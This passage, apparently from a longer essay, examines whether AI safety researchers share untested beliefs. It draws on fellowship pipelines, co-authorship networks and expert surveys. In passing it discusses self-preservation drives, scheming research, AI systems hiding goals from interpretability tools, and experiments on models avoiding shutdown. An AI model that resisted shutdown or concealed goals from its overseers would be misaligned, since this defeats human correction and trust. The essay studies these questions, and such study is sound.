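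One idea from this literature is instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Few people outside the field know it well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that 63% had never heard of the idea or knew only its name. The experts who knew least about such concepts also worried least about catastrophe. The paper concludes that the field should explain its concepts better, but the causation may run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

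Many alignment researchers discuss their work on two websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, even people who already work in alignment need the trust of existing members, which they can earn by posting good work on LessWrong. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied online forums, career advising, forecasting and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. These communities include effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

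*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on that study to warn of an intellectual monoculture. The study describes how an error could spread but does not measure how similar the members' beliefs are.

People also move between a fairly small number of employers. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, cites the evaluator METR, which began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people who used to work for Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently recruited a team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger.

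### Fellowships that serve several agendas

MATS, a 10-to-12-week fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, trains people for all four alternative agendas. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The participating groups included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alignment Research Center and LawZero. The theory track offers projects on agent foundations, the theory of interpretability, and AI systems that can prove their outputs correct. MATS's *LawZero*, a page about the nonprofit's projects for fellows, lists agent foundations and formal methods among Yoshua Bengio's areas and interpretability among a colleague's.

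Many fellows stay in the field. In 2025, MATS reported that it had trained more than 450 researchers in three and a half years. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% were working on AI safety or security. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its four-month Fellows Program since early 2025. Over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time.

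Mentors propose the projects in Anthropic's program and LawZero's part of MATS, so a fellow's first paper may start from a mentor's assumptions. Mentors can also affect fellows' later careers. According to an unsigned analysis of a 2025 MATS alumni survey, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the program with improving their skills, 30 said it strengthened their résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. Successful alumni were probably more likely to respond.

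The same analysis describes how MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows from about 2,200 applicants. On the track for experimental work, research skills made up half of an applicant's score. MATS multiplied that half by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen projects, by 0.85 if it was from a neighboring area and by 0.6 if it was from a distant one. A distant background could therefore lower an applicant's score by up to a fifth of the maximum. This is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, but it makes it harder for people with unusual backgrounds to get in, although it measures their experience and not their opinions.

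Fellowships can also expose people to disagreement about what the field needs. Someone who went through both the MATS theory track and Anthropic's fellowship would hear two quite different views. The MATS track is based on the premise that some of the hardest alignment problems "will not be settled by simply scaling current empirical techniques", while Anthropic's fellows work on empirical questions that fit the company's priorities.

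### What co-authorship reveals

*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by a group of social science PhD students, maps the co-authorship links among the 1,815 people who wrote 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Over 95% of them belonged to a single connected network. Authors who had listed several affiliations were less than 10% of the total but over 60% of those who scored highest on a measure of how much each author connects other people. Most of them had changed employers in mid-career.

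The students chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and using reading lists popular in the community, so they were more likely to miss outsiders. One commenter pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers. The result about affiliations is also partly to be expected, because someone who writes many papers has more chances both to change employers and to connect other authors.

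People connected in such a network may not agree, or even know each other. Bengio is the only person who co-wrote both the original guaranteed safe AI paper and the 2025 Scientist AI paper. That alone connects everyone who wrote the first paper with everyone who wrote the second, although many of them may never have worked together.

Roytburg and Miller studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics on a much larger scale. Ethics researchers concentrate on present harms such as biased decisions, so they could notice mistakes that safety researchers share. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers from 12 conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with about 51% if authors had paired up at random.

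The 83.1% figure overstates the divide. Judging by the study's other percentages, it leaves out authors who had published on both subjects, and they were 51% of those with at least two papers. But the study counted a paper as mixed if it contained even one keyword from each field, so some of these authors may have had little involvement in the other field.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between safety and ethics research as fragile because they run through a few people, but most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network and would exist without any divide between the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and still on 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels.

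Neither study measures how often people work on more than one of the four alternative agendas. That measurement would be more useful for judging whether those agendas share errors.

### Three beliefs the agendas may share

Field asked experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

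| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

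These numbers are rough. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them.

The safety researchers in the survey were not especially united in believing that danger comes mainly from AI systems that pursue goals. They were only slightly more likely than academics to expect AI to have self-preservation drives, and they disagreed only mildly with the idea that AI will remain a tool. They stood out much more in doubting that people could always turn off a badly behaved system.

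Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which takes part in MATS, have also criticized the belief. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on whether AI systems scheme with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that AI researchers should avoid the same mistakes. In a passage quoted by Transformer, they add that most papers claiming to find "rogue" behavior come from a "small set of overlapping authors" who expect AGI soon. They do not dismiss the risk, but they want more rigorous experiments.

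If the belief is false, some of the four agendas would lose more of their value than others. Verified software would still keep out human attackers, and interpretability tools could help explain ordinary mistakes. Scientist AI might still make useful predictions, but the danger that its lack of goals protects against would hardly exist. The shutdown research in agent foundations would lose most of its purpose.

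**Advanced AI will resemble today's systems.** Only 27% of all experts in Field's survey agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, but the safety researchers leaned toward agreement. Much of the work on alternative agendas relies on this belief being at least roughly true, because interpretability tools, Thornley's training method and LawZero's planned predictor all depend on neural networks.

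The field has moved toward this belief over time. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as publications, grants and new organizations. Foundational and strategic work fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety work rose to about 60%. The exact percentages mean little, because the first period contains only nine events and the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly. But MIRI's departure from technical research fits the trend.

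Researchers may have followed one another or responded separately to the success of large language models. Either way, the belief has held up well. Since Field's survey, AI systems have solved major open problems in mathematics, which makes the safety researchers' answer look better than the academics'. Agent foundations researchers are the main dissenters among the four agendas, because they want results that also apply to completely different kinds of AI system.

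**The problem is chiefly technical.** The field as a whole does not seem to hold this belief. People who work on technical agendas presumably think that technical work is worth doing, but they need not think that it is enough. *A genealogy of AI safety* includes 82 events other than grants between 2024 and mid-2026, of which 26 concern governance and 12 concern interpretability. MIRI now concentrates on policy, and Ammann's program at ARIA has turned toward making society more resilient.

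AI ethics researchers object to it more fundamentally. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as one of justice and ask whose interests an AI system serves. If the ethics researchers are right about where the main harm lies, an AI system could obey its owner perfectly and still do great damage to everyone else. None of the four alternative agendas would prevent that, although a safety specification could forbid some of the damage if its writers included it.

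### How much the disagreements show

Experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. People within the safety community disagree too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts. Many held what the interviewer called traditional views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to these views than expected.

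People who use the same forum can also be skeptical of a popular agenda. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports polls held mainly on the Effective Altruism Forum, with an average of 96 votes each. In one, 84% of voters agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools. A separate panel of 14 researchers was almost evenly split. Neither group is representative, and about half the panel works mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has gone further and called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided".

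But people can reach very different conclusions from the same premise. Suppose two researchers both see a 90% chance that companies will build extremely powerful AI and a 90% chance that such AI would pursue goals of its own. One thinks there is a 90% chance that those goals would conflict with ours and a 90% chance that safeguards would then fail. Multiplying the four numbers gives a 66% chance of catastrophe. The other puts the last two chances at 20% and 10%, which gives 1.6%.

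The two could argue for years and look completely independent. But if the true chance that powerful AI would pursue its own goals is only 10%, both have overestimated it ninefold. Disputes between agendas may work the same way. A supporter of interpretability and a supporter of agent foundations can disagree about whether anyone can detect a hidden goal while both assume that hidden goals are the main risk.

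People with other backgrounds are more likely to question such a premise. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) analyzed the terms used in peer-reviewed AI safety papers and found four clusters. One covered controlling agents safely under constraints in uncertain environments, a problem control engineers also face with physical machines. The paper treats AI safety as a natural extension of older work on making technology safe, so a reader could enter the field this way without first accepting a theory about superintelligence.

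Researchers in China could provide another independent view. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, 20% of the most-cited AI safety articles have Chinese authors, 58% have American authors and 15% have European authors. The count covers only articles with an English title or abstract, and it does not measure the authors' beliefs. Chinese researchers may have read the same well-known papers as researchers elsewhere, in which case agreement between them would be weaker evidence than their geographic distance suggests.

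### Telling a common error from common evidence

Shared beliefs are often correct. Aircraft engineers around the world learn the same aerodynamics, and their agreement is credible because airplanes built on those principles fly. Alignment researchers have no such test for their beliefs about future AI. If a hundred of them accept a claim because they read the same essay, their agreement adds very little to the essay's arguments. It would count for much more if each of them had examined the evidence.

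MATS could measure how much its training affects beliefs by surveying applicants who narrowly won a place and applicants who narrowly missed one, before the program and again two years later. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a later difference in their beliefs would probably be due to the fellowship and the jobs it led to. The surveys would not measure whether that influence made people's beliefs more accurate.

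To test accuracy, researchers from each agenda could predict the results of, say, 40 planned experiments, such as how often a new model tries to avoid being shut down. People who rely on the same evidence will sometimes be wrong together, but if they have no shared bias, their predictions should be too high about as often as too low. If all the groups predicted too much misconduct in 30 of the 40, a shared bias would be a likely explanation, since chance alone would produce 30 or more overestimates only about once in a thousand times. This calculation assumes that the experiments are independent, so they should use different models and situations.

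Such forecasts can't settle beliefs about systems that don't exist yet, but the field could ask outsiders to examine the evidence for those beliefs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code under which researchers would publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their own methods, so that people outside the community could challenge their claims. Control engineers or ethics researchers could then receive the raw transcripts and data, without the original researchers' interpretation, and write their own lists of dangers. If most of the lists included hidden goals, that would be good reason to think the evidence supports that concern. If most included a danger that none of the four agendas addresses, researchers would have a specific mistake to investigate.
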